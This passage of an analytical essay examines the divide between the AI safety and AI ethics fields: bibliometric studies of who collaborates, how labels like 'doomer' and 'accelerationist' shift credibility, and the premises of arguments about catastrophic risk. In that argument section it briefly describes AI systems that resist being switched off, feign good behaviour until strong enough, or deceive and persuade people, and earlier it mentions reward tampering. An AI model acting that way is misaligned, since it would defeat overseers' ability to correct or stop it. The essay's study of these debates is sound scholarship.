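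Like Tyndall, researchers in both fields can also describe their work differently as the argument requires. AI ethics researchers can present themselves as the empirical side when they argue with AI safety researchers, since they study documented harms instead of forecasts. They can stress history and power, which are hard to measure, when they argue with engineers who want to reduce fairness to a formula. AI safety researchers can present their work as the technical side of the debate, although the case for their most distinctive worry rests partly on philosophical arguments about systems that nobody has built. As with Tyndall, this need not be dishonest, since each field does both kinds of work.

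Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe researchers' habit of answering hard questions about values or governance with a call to focus on the technical work, which protects the researchers' autonomy. A related argument is that competition between companies and countries leaves developers little control over what AI does to society. This may be true, but like the panel's argument in 1982, it places much of the responsibility elsewhere. AI ethics researchers tend to reject it and hold developers accountable for what they build.

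Some critics think the boundary mainly protects industry. Tech Policy Press's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced a 2024 special issue of the journal First Monday on the ideologies of AI. They argue that wealthy industrialists limit what mainstream computer science publications can print, and that shaping talk about the industry is "a form of power that cannot be named inside of computer science". Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, runs a conference that publishes work on surveillance and the mistreatment of data workers.

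### How "AI safety" can join people who disagree

A vague term can also help people cooperate. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer used "boundary object" for something that several communities share but each understands in its own way. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang 2024) applies the idea to "AI safety".

He compares two American documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated safety as the prevention of unintended harm in ordinary use, including discrimination, and relied on measures such as independent audits. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 dealt mainly with AI models that could cause mass casualties or great financial damage. A model could satisfy either document without satisfying the other. The word "safety" appears in both, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it for matters ranging from civil rights and lost jobs to biological weapons, so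 people who would have disagreed about a definition could all support the order.

The vagueness also causes problems. Wang points to American limits on chip exports to China, which the government adopted mostly for competitive reasons. Because the limits also slow the spread of the most advanced AI, people can describe them as a safety measure. He warns that this description hides a trade-off, since rising tension between the two countries could make a catastrophe more likely. Wang is more critical of the existential-risk view of safety than of the alternatives, but the export example should also trouble people who hold that view.

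In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition under which research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This definition would include much work in AI ethics, but they find that it conflicts with how AI safety researchers and organisations often talk about their field. The label can therefore be a boundary object in a government document, where different groups can share it while interpreting it differently, and still be used to exclude people when hiring.

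### The culture of the AI safety field

"AI safety" is also the name of a community with its own institutions. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) studied how that community formed. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (a view that gives great moral weight to the distant future) have merged into a single "epistemic community". By this they mean a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge.

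The researchers examined four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. To show how these fit together, they imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds online forums about AI and the future. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the same forums in her spare time. By then the community has influenced her reading, friendships and career. Its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so its ideas reach well beyond the forums.

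Money helped the community grow. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved when his company went bankrupt that year, but the community survived.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, draws a warning from the work of Ahmed and colleagues. It summarises them as finding close-knit networks, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that everyone comes to think alike. Trust saves time in any field because nobody can check everything, but it becomes a problem when members accept a claim because of who made it and outsiders cannot test it.

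Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine AI ethics in depth, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh know of no equivalent study of that field. Without one, nobody can say whether close networks and shared moral commitments are unusual features of AI safety or common in young research fields. The difference matters because a description like the one Ahmed and colleagues give can itself be boundary-work. They write that the AI safety community "fuses" its moral convictions with its claims to knowledge, which invites doubt about those claims, though AI ethics researchers also have strong moral convictions.

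Much of the community grew up outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's burdens by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. Even without labels, people who publish on forums would have had fewer chances to meet people who publish in journals.

### Who writes papers with whom

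In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, most of them on machine learning or language processing. They kept papers containing at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to check the titles and abstracts and discard papers that were not mainly about either field. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

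Each paper's score was the number of safety terms it matched divided by the total number of safety and ethics terms it matched. A score of 1 meant a pure safety paper, 0 meant a pure ethics paper, and anything in between meant a mixed one. The sample was 44.6% pure safety, 45.9% pure ethics and 9.5% mixed. Roytburg and Miller scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. Some of this follows from the method, because a joint paper counts towards both authors' scores and pulls them closer. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together, since that paper would have made at least one of them mixed. Roytburg and Miller tested their result against networks with shuffled labels or rearranged links, but both procedures remove the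 connection between a joint paper and its authors' scores, so neither corrects for this effect.

Their other network avoids this problem because it links papers that share an author, and a paper's score depends only on its own wording. In that network, 71.2% of links were between papers in the same field, compared with about half expected by chance. The separation is still clear, though it exists partly because people tend to keep working on the same subject.

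Roytburg and Miller also found that a few people connect the two fields. They report in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections, and their detailed results give a similar figure for authors. Of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers, 88.1% pass through the best-connected 5% of authors and 58.0% through the top 1%. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share passing through the top 1% fell to zero. When they removed 400, the share of collaborations within a field rose from 83.1% to 90.7%.

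They conclude that exchange between the fields is fragile, but their own comparison suggests that exchange between any two groups in this network would be fragile, because it would depend heavily on the network's busiest members. When they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, 86.4% of the chains still passed through the top 5% of authors and 52.9% through the top 1%. Removing 100 authors reduced the top 1%'s share to zero, as it had with the real labels.

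The lengths of the chains add a further complication. This table gives the share of pairs linked by a chain of co-authors of at most a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Chains of up to five steps connect 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, less than the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random. They connect an even smaller share of pairs of ethics researchers. Safety researchers are the most closely connected, which fits Ahmed and colleagues' description of the safety community. AI ethics looks more like a loose collection of smaller groups than a rival camp.

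The classification also relies on a distinction that the two fields dispute. The instructions to the language model defined AI safety by its "technical challenges" and AI ethics by its "societal, moral, and philosophical implications". The word lists put "jailbreaking" under safety and "deepfakes" under ethics, though both concern the misuse of AI. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that different categories could give different results.

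### What the two fields write about

Researchers who rarely write together may still work on the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for shared problems in 3,550 papers, which they sorted by source rather than vocabulary. The 1,770 ethics papers were the complete proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences from 2018 onwards. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to AI safety, so they took the 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from the publications of 35 organisations and some individual researchers.

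The researchers used software to find words and topics that often occurred together, and drew up detailed lists from the results of the risks and remedies each field discusses. One of them then read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories, once using the list for its own field and once using both lists combined. They treated an ethics paper in a safety category, or a safety paper in an ethics category, as evidence of overlap.

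Only the ethics papers gave much attention to software that manages workers, data collected without consent, or people who cannot appeal an automated decision. Only the safety papers gave much attention to AI systems that improve themselves, tamper with their own reward signals, or write out reasoning that does not reflect how they reached an answer.

Seven kinds of risk appeared in both fields, including AI systems that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data and malicious use. The fields often approached the same risk for different reasons. For example, ethics researchers wanted explanations of an AI system's decisions so that people could hold someone accountable when it failed, while safety researchers wanted them to prevent the failure. Both fields also studied how to learn what people value and build it into AI systems.

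The wording of the two sets of papers has grown more alike, mainly because safety papers now read more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more uniform, which could explain some of this change. Another weakness is that one person assigned all the categories, and a second reader might have drawn the line between "shared" and "separate" elsewhere, particularly for broad categories like governance.

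### Whether labels cause the separation

Roytburg and Miller think the barriers between the fields are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the subjects overlap so much. This is plausible, but social and institutional barriers include much more than labels.

Any of several differences could have produced separate networks of safety and ethics researchers, even if nobody had ever used those labels to sort them. Someone trained in law or sociology and someone who studies the internal workings of neural networks may have little to offer each other on a particular paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers often involve members of the public in their studies, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety work has also received money from effective altruist donors, who had their own priorities. Finally, the two fields publish in different places, and people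 often find collaborators at conferences.

Labels may also result from a separation between groups rather than cause it. Two groups that already trained and published separately would need names, and outsiders would soon treat the named groups as camps. The labels could then keep the groups apart.

Comparing researchers with the same training, methods, subject and employer would provide better evidence. If those with different labels still collaborated less often than those who shared one, the label would be a more likely cause. It would also help to know whether collaboration fell after the public quarrels of 2023, which Roytburg and Miller's results do not show because they combined six years of papers. If it fell among people who had previously worked together and had not changed subjects or jobs, the drop would be hard to attribute to training.

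An experiment could test this more directly by sending researchers the same proposal for a joint project, described at random as AI safety or AI ethics, and asking whether they would take part. A similar test would be to check whether different people submit papers to a conference after it changes its name but keeps its topics, funding and organisers. Neither bibliometric study tried either approach. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that they did not examine funding or the social differences between the communities, and that these may be the main causes of the hostility.

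### Whether the division is false

Bristow and colleagues call the opposition between the two fields a "false binary" and describe each stereotype in detail to show how poorly it fits. Like other labels in the debate, the two names group together separate questions, such as whether companies gain from talk of extinction and whether powerful models should be freely downloadable. Many people's combined answers to these questions fit neither stereotype. The camps don't match political divisions either, since people on both the left and the right take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously.

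They also list what the fields share. People in both generally don't trust technology companies to regulate themselves, support many of the same policies, and worry that design flaws will be hard to reverse once AI is in wide use. One of Roytburg and Miller's figures gives this argument some support. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both lists, though a single term from each was enough to count.

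The reply is that AI safety and AI ethics differ in substance, and Bristow and colleagues accept much of this. They think the dispute stems partly from disagreement over the likelihood of AI systems that escape human control. AI safety researchers generally expect such systems to become possible if the technology keeps developing, while AI ethics researchers generally consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. The fields also tend to differ in whom they prioritize, with AI safety leaning towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and AI ethics towards protecting those who already bear the heaviest burdens. The word "schism", which Roytburg and Miller use, may mislead by implying that a single field split. AI ethics grew out of research on bias and the social study of technology, and AI safety out of older questions about controlling machines.

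These are differences between averages, and many members of a field can reject its typical view. The binary describes fairly accurately what the two literatures emphasise, but it does not predict what a particular researcher thinks. It also combines a disagreement about facts with one about values. Evidence about what AI systems can do may change a researcher's mind about loss of control, but it cannot settle how she should weigh future generations against people suffering injustice now.

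## How labels change who is believed and who speaks

Few people can check whether a future AI system would escape human control, so most must rely partly on what others tell them. Giving a message less weight because of who sends it is called source discounting. It can be sensible, as when a buyer ignores a salesman's praise for a car. A factional label can also lead people to discount what a speaker says, if it makes them think the speaker would give the same warning or reassurance whatever the evidence.

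### One warning, two listeners

Suppose a listener thinks a danger is 10% likely to be real and then hears a warning about it. An informative source warns 80% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. An uninformative source warns half the time in either case. The listener thinks this source is informative with probability t.

If t is 0.9, the chance of hearing a warning when the danger is real is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.77. When there is no danger, the chance is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.23. A warning is therefore about 3.3 times as likely if the danger is real. The listener multiplies the odds of danger by that ratio, following Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, become 3.3 to 9, or about 27%. If t is 0.1, the two chances are 0.53 and 0.47, so a warning is only slightly more likely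 if the danger is real, and the probability rises from 10% to about 11%.

| Trust in each source (t) | Belief after one warning | Belief after three independent warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 14% |

A label that lowers t can keep two reasonable people disagreeing for a long time. After starting with the same belief, hearing the same three warnings and reasoning correctly, a trusting listener can think the danger probable while a distrustful one still thinks it unlikely. The distrustful listener would need about ten independent warnings to reach the 27% that the trusting listener reached after one.

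The warning itself also lowers the listener's trust, t, from 0.9 to about 0.82. The listener thinks the danger unlikely and so expects an informative source to usually stay silent, which makes a warning some evidence that the source is uninformative. People with surprising views lose some credibility this way even if nobody labels them. If the listener then learns from the word "doomer" only that the speaker expects a catastrophe, lowering t again would count the same fact twice.

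### When distrust is justified

Lowering t is reasonable when a label gives real information about how someone forms or reports opinions. An investor in AI companies may say that AI is safe whether or not it is. A group whose donors pay it to publicise a danger may be slow to announce that the danger has passed. A record of failed predictions is also a good reason to distrust the people who made them, but it is weak evidence about the judgement of others who share their label and hold very different estimates.

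Warnings from a close network call for a different correction because they may not be independent. If three people read the same forums and take their estimates from one another, a listener should count their warnings as closer to one than three, but should not ignore that one. The same applies to assurances from three investors who repeat one another.

Listeners seem to distinguish between reasons for distrust, though not always well. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 college students unfamiliar scientific claims, such as that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some claims came with a criticism of the research or the scientist. The table shows how much each criticism lowered support for the claim on a six-point scale.

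| Criticism | Average fall in support |
|---|---|
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this research | 0.70 |
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 |
| The scientist was a paid consultant to the manufacturer | 0.59 |
| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 |

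The last two effects were too small to distinguish reliably from zero. An allegation about money did about as much damage as a real flaw in the research, even though a paid consultant can still run a good study. A vague insult did little. This suggests that "Doomer Industrial Complex" may harm people's credibility more than "doomer" alone, because it implies a financial motive. But the result may not carry over to AI, because many people already have opinions about AI to defend, and the students had none about foot powder.

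### Labels for claims and labels for people

Calling a claim a "conspiracy theory" may not make people believe it less. The label is dismissive, and few people accept it for their own views, even those who think the American government carried out the 9/11 attacks. Wood (2016), in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*, asked 150 Americans to rate how likely various claims were, calling them "conspiracy theories" for some participants and "ideas" for others. He expected the label to make the claims less believable, but participants gave the speculative ones an average of 2.46 out of 5 under either name. The label also made no clear difference to ratings of claims that described real events, such as the government's secret mind-control experiments.

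People might already have made up their minds about such claims, so Wood invented a scandal for a second experiment. He had 802 Americans read a news story in which Canada's governing party denied using public money for its re-election campaign. The headline called the accusations either "conspiracy theories" or "corruption allegations". Belief in the accusations averaged 4.81 out of 7 with the first headline and 4.89 with the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was large enough for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect.

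The British Psychological Society's *Labelling something a “conspiracy theory” does little to stop people from believing it* describes a later study that also found no effect. The researchers then asked 199 students how much they agreed with various statements and how readily they would call each one a conspiracy theory. The less the students believed a statement, the more readily they applied the label. People who call a warning "doomer talk" may likewise have rejected it before they chose the label.

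Wood offers two reasons not to generalise too far from his results. First, his participants answered anonymously, and they might have been warier of a "conspiracy theory" in front of their friends. Second, films make conspiracies exciting but tend to portray believers as paranoid, so the label could damage a person's reputation without making the theory less believable. The second reason matters for the AI debate because "doomer" and "decel" are labels for people.

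Experiments on stereotypes of activists come closer to this. In 2013 Nadia Bashir and colleagues reported that Canadians and Americans tended to picture feminists and environmentalists as militant and eccentric. In one of their experiments, described by Jarrett (2014) in *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists*, students read about either a "typical" feminist who attended rallies or an atypical one who raised money at social events. All the students then read the same article about the obstacles women face, supposedly written by that feminist. Those who had read about the typical feminist were less inclined to act in support of women's rights themselves. The researchers linked this to seeing her as militant and eccentric. They got a similar result with an environmentalist and 140 American participants, who were also reluctant to associate with such a person.

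Bashir's team varied what the activist did but not the words used to describe her. They also measured what people intended to do, so a student could have agreed with the whole article and still not wanted to join in. If "doomer" brings an odd or gloomy person to mind, a movement might lose supporters without any change in what the public thinks about the risk. Bashir told the University of Toronto that her research was about how people see activists, and that real activists may be nothing like the stereotype.

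### Scientists who take sides

Many scientists fear that they will lose the public's trust if they recommend a policy. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in 2014 on more than 1,200 American adults and published the results in 2017. Each participant read a short biography of Dr Dave Wilson, a fictional climate expert, and one Facebook post by him. The six versions of the post ranged from a report of carbon dioxide levels to a call for a specific policy. One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation that Wilson kept his credibility even when he called for limits on emissions from coal-fired power plants. His credibility fell only when he recommended building more nuclear power plants, and Eos reports that the drop was slight.

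The study did not cover rallies, opinion articles or civil disobedience. Conservatives found Wilson less credible than other participants did, whether or not he recommended anything. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings in a commentary reported in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), but warned scientists not to treat them as permission to speak without considering the consequences.

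Follow-up work showed that the effect on a scientist's credibility depends on the subject. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) asked 2,453 American adults about a scientist who discussed flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. The researchers later found errors in their data and published corrected figures in 2019. Recommending a controversial solution, rather than only giving information, made the scientist less credible on flu and more credible on severe weather. It made no clear difference on marijuana or climate change.

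Scientists who show a party allegiance risk losing credibility. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024) asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose tweets showed their political leanings. Participants rated politically neutral scientists the most credible. Credibility ratings were 39% lower for strong Republicans, 11% lower for strong Democrats, and less than 10% lower for moderates of either party. Much of the penalty came from participants with opposing politics. A second sample of 2,000 Americans gave the same main results.

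These findings are compatible with Kotcher's, because his participants thought all of Wilson's posts were more scientific than political, whereas the tweets in the later study showed which party a scientist favoured. "Doomer" and "accelerationist" probably work more like a party allegiance than a policy recommendation, because listeners learn from them which side a speaker is on, and group identity can itself be a reason for distrust. But most Americans know the parties far better than any faction in the AI debate, so the penalties for these labels could be much smaller.

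### The missing experiments on AI labels

No published experiment appears to have tested whether calling someone a "doomer", an "accelerationist" or an "effective altruist" changes how much people believe them. Field came fairly close by randomly giving AI experts one of four passages. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Because the passages differed in argument and style as well as author, a difference in response could not be attributed to an author's reputation, let alone to a label.

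A public event at Harvard in March 2026 provides some evidence that people will listen to speakers whom critics call doomers. The event was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that the risk of extinction is very high. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares 89 people's answers from before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development causes extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20% lowered them.

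The audience had chosen to attend and was already unusually worried, and nobody varied how the speakers were introduced. The experts may also have changed their minds less just because they had heard the arguments before. A proper test would give people the same warning from a speaker with the same qualifications and vary only the label. It would also need to measure belief in the warning separately from trust in the speaker, because Wood's and Bashir's results suggest that the two can differ.

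### The fear of crying wolf

A label can also discourage people from speaking. Climate scientists have faced accusations of alarmism for decades. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) reviewed comparisons of past forecasts with later events and found that scientists had underestimated the changes more often than they had overestimated them. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, projected that sea levels would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 they rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. There were exceptions, such as the panel's first report, which predicted more warming than occurred. Brysse and colleagues call the tendency to underestimate "erring on the side of least drama".

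In one of their cases, NASA scientists said in February 1992 that a major hole could open in the ozone layer over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than they expected, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times called the warning "the cry of the apocalyptic". A NASA spokesman said the agency would not put out another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". A large Arctic hole did form in 2011, after an unusually long cold spell in the upper atmosphere.

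Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that climate scientists' own best guesses often pointed to more severe change than the figures in IPCC reports. Neil Harris, another contributor to the reports, thought that industry's attacks on a lead author of the 1995 report had made his successors more careful.

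The researchers do not think that fear of being called alarmist explains everything. Scientists admire restraint and detachment, and these values discourage dramatic conclusions even when no one outside science is watching. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, although no industry or political party had a stake in the answer. Brysse and colleagues also reviewed only a few forecasts, and some were too low for ordinary technical reasons, such as poor models of ice sheets.

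Self-censorship misleads listeners who do not allow for it, because silence is evidence too. In the earlier example with t at 0.9, a listener who asks the source about the danger and hears no warning should lower the estimate from 10% to about 3%. But if half of all sources who would have warned keep quiet for fear of ridicule, the estimate should fall only to about 7%. A listener who does not know about the fear will still lower it to about 3%, less than half the correct figure.

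### Misjudging what others think

People can also stay silent because they wrongly believe they are in a minority, a mistake psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Geiger and Swim (2016), in *Climate of silence*, studied it among students at Pennsylvania State University. Most students there were at least somewhat concerned about climate change, but only 30% of those in a pilot study realised that most others were concerned.

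In the first main study, 305 students who did not doubt climate change imagined a conversation turning to the weather during a group project. They rated how likely they were to bring up climate change, on a scale from −2 to 2. Students who knew that most others were concerned averaged −0.23, and those who thought most others were doubtful averaged −0.85. Because Geiger and Swim had only asked about existing beliefs, they could not rule out that other differences between the two groups explained the gap.

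They therefore ran a classroom experiment with 194 students. Each student used an electronic clicker to report an opinion on climate change, and the experimenter then displayed a fake graph of the class's answers, showing either that most of the class was concerned or that most of it was not. Students were more willing to join a discussion when they thought the class agreed with them, and this was equally true of those who doubted climate change and those who worried about it.

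Both studies traced the reluctance to a fear of seeming incompetent. Geiger and Swim also asked whether students expected to come across as alarmists, complainers or environmentalists. Those expectations were unrelated to what students believed about others' opinions, so they cannot explain the silence. Avoiding a label is a different motive from avoiding embarrassment, although a label that implies foolishness could prompt both.

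Silence then makes the mistake harder to correct. Sandra Geiger, who led a 2025 study of the same problem in several countries, explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Pro-Climate Sentiments Are More Common Than You Think* that when people say nothing, others conclude that they do not care. The 128 scientists whom Alabrese and colleagues surveyed also misjudged others' reactions, overestimating how much political posts damage a scientist's credibility. Many said they hesitated to share political views online.

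### Silence in AI research

Several writers have described similar pressures in AI. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, observed that the idea of extinction by AI first became popular through science fiction, and called sensational media coverage "a deterrent for some academics". *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists reasons people have given for keeping concerns private, including the fear that public discussion could cost the field its research funding, bring regulation or harm its reputation.

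Neither work measured how many researchers held back. No survey or interview study appears to have asked AI researchers whether they hide their worries to avoid being called "doomers", or hide their doubts to avoid being called "accelerationists" or "deniers". The pressure to hide worries has probably eased since 2020, now that company heads have signed a statement about extinction and most of Field's experts think the risks deserve concern. But the Pennsylvania students also belonged to a majority, and many did not know it. A researcher who thinks the danger is small might feel the same reluctance to say so at an AI safety conference.

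People can also stay out of a discussion because they object to its terms. AI Impacts, a research group, invited about 20,000 researchers to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. Half of those who answered put it at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many others refused for the same reason, the published estimates would be too high. One refusal does not show that this happened, and worried researchers may also have had reasons not to reply.

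### Whether disbelief is an injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in her book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), calls it testimonial injustice when a listener's prejudice leads them to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Honest mistakes do not count, because they do not involve resisting the evidence as prejudice does. One of her main examples is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury refuses to believe Tom Robinson, a black man, despite strong evidence of his innocence.

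Fricker calls such a case systematic, because racial prejudice would harm Robinson in every part of his life. She also recognises incidental cases, which are confined to one setting. For example, a journal's referees might have a dogmatic prejudice against a research method and disbelieve anyone who uses it.

The concept fits powerful speakers poorly. When the head of an AI company warns that the technology could kill everyone, listeners may reasonably suspect that he wants his product to sound impressive. He may deserve to lose some credibility, in which case there is no injustice. If they dismiss him without considering any evidence, they may wrong him, but only incidentally, since he can still meet ministers, fund research and buy advertising. Much the same is true of an investor whom critics dismiss as an accelerationist.

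But a movement's wealth does not protect everyone in it. If reviewers rejected a doctoral student's work on loss of control as "doomer" speculation, she would resemble Fricker's author with the unpopular method, even if rich donors supported other people in her field. Former employees who warn about AI companies may have a large audience for a few weeks and little protection afterwards, and some came under political attack in 2026. Their inside knowledge is a reason to trust them more, although a listener can fairly ask whether they have a grievance.

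A label would most strongly affect who is believed when it reinforces an older prejudice. Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists may judge a woman more harshly than a man for a dramatic warning, because of the stereotype that women are emotional, but they leave this for others to test. A warehouse worker who objects to the software that manages her might face something similar if her employer calls her a "decel", and unlike a chief executive, she may have no other way to make anyone listen.

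## How labels change which arguments are answered

A listener who distrusts a speaker can still check the reasons the speaker gives. People often skip that step when they treat a label as a reply. One way to test whether a reply addresses an argument is to list the argument's premises and ask which of them the reply makes less believable.

### The case for catastrophic risk

A short version of the argument has four premises.

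1. Capability: people may build AI systems far better than humans at planning, research and persuasion.
2. Goals: these systems may end up with goals that differ from the ones people meant to give them.
3. Correction: people may fail to notice or fix the difference in time.
4. Harm: a very capable system with the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe.

Häggström defends the capability premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence through a crude search that is unlikely to have found the best possible design. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the goals premise with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. The correction premise relies on "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to keep running, gather resources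 and protect the goal from changes. Such a system might resist being switched off, or behave well until it was strong enough not to need to. Even without robots, it could cause harm by deceiving or persuading people into acting for it.

A critic needs to weaken only one premise to lower the estimated chance of catastrophe. Suppose someone thinks the capability premise is 80% likely and gives the others 50%, 40% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 8%. A good argument that AI systems will nearly always have the goals their makers intended might cut the second figure from 50% to 10%, and the total to 1.6%. *The Economics of p(doom)* also divides the probability of doom into four parts, though it calls estimating them "a daunting task".

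Calling the speaker a "doomer" doesn't change these numbers, because it only restates the conclusion with disapproval, and "cult" doesn't change them either. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics of the extinction debate, cites a Washington Post article in which some critics said that claims about extinction "sound closer to a religion than research". "Cult" may be a reason to give a close-knit group's testimony less weight, but a reader can assess the story of Midas without trusting anybody's estimate.

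The label "science fiction" is closer to a premise, because it implies that such capable machines will not exist. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell dismissed the risk as "just science fiction" in a public debate in June 2023. Häggström replies that a moon landing would have sounded like science fiction in 1920, and smartphones in 1980. He chose predictions that came true, and many others did not, so his examples show only that a prediction's resemblance to fiction does not determine whether it will come true.

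Mitchell has also made a substantive objection. In an interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, she said of a superintelligent system, "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values". This addresses the goals premise. Its defenders answer with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, so a system might understand human values without sharing them. Readers can decide which side has the stronger case, but the label "science fiction" contains no argument for them to assess.

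"Industry hype" is the most useful of the four replies because it includes a claim about capability that can be tested. Companies gain when customers think their AI is powerful, and also when customers and governments think it is under control. Anyone who discounts the companies' boasts about capability because of this incentive should equally doubt their assurances about safety.

None of these labels indicates whether AI systems will have the wrong goals or whether people could correct them. Field asked the experts in the survey about objections that address these questions, and the table matches some of their answers to the premises.

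| Premise | Nearest label | Objection that addresses it | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | "Science fiction", "industry hype" | AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Goals | None | Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| Correction | None | We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Harm | None | An AI without robots could not do much damage | Not asked |

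### The case for rapid development

The argument for building AI quickly is just as easy to set out.

1. Benefits: advanced AI may cure diseases, reduce poverty and speed up science.
2. Delay: if it arrives later, people will die or suffer whom it could have helped.
3. Safety: going more slowly would not reduce the dangers enough to make up for this.

Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is "a form of murder" follows only if the safety premise is true as well as the other two. Hypothetically, if advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, delaying it by a year would result in 10 million deaths. But the world has about 8 billion people, so the delay would still prevent more deaths on average than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point. People who care equally about the sick can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about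 whether a delay would reduce the risk by that much.

"Accelerationist", like "doomer", restates the conclusion. "Shill" implies that the speaker is paid to say it, which is a reason to check the speaker's figures on benefits and safety but not evidence that they are wrong. "Denier" is aimed at the safety premise. The word gets its force from the climate debate, where deniers reject measurements of past warming, but someone who doubts that AI will take over rejects a forecast. Field took his categories of objection from a 2021 paper by Roman Yampolskiy that he cites as *AI Risk Denialism*. Despite that title, the categories are useful because they separate technical doubts from doubts about priorities, which need different answers.

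Accelerationists also attack motives instead of premises. In his manifesto, as quoted in Prospect, Andreessen condemns his opponents for a "nihilistic wish" for "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death". Someone who wants a delay to prevent extinction wants the opposite, though they may be mistaken about whether a delay would help.

### TESCREAL and the origins of an idea

"Doomer" and "accelerationist" divide people into opposing camps, but the acronym TESCREAL groups them together. Its letters stand for transhumanism (using technology to enhance people radically), extropianism (the first organised transhumanist movement), singularitarianism (the expectation that AI will improve itself until it far surpasses us), cosmism (colonising and re-engineering the universe), rationalism (a community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism.

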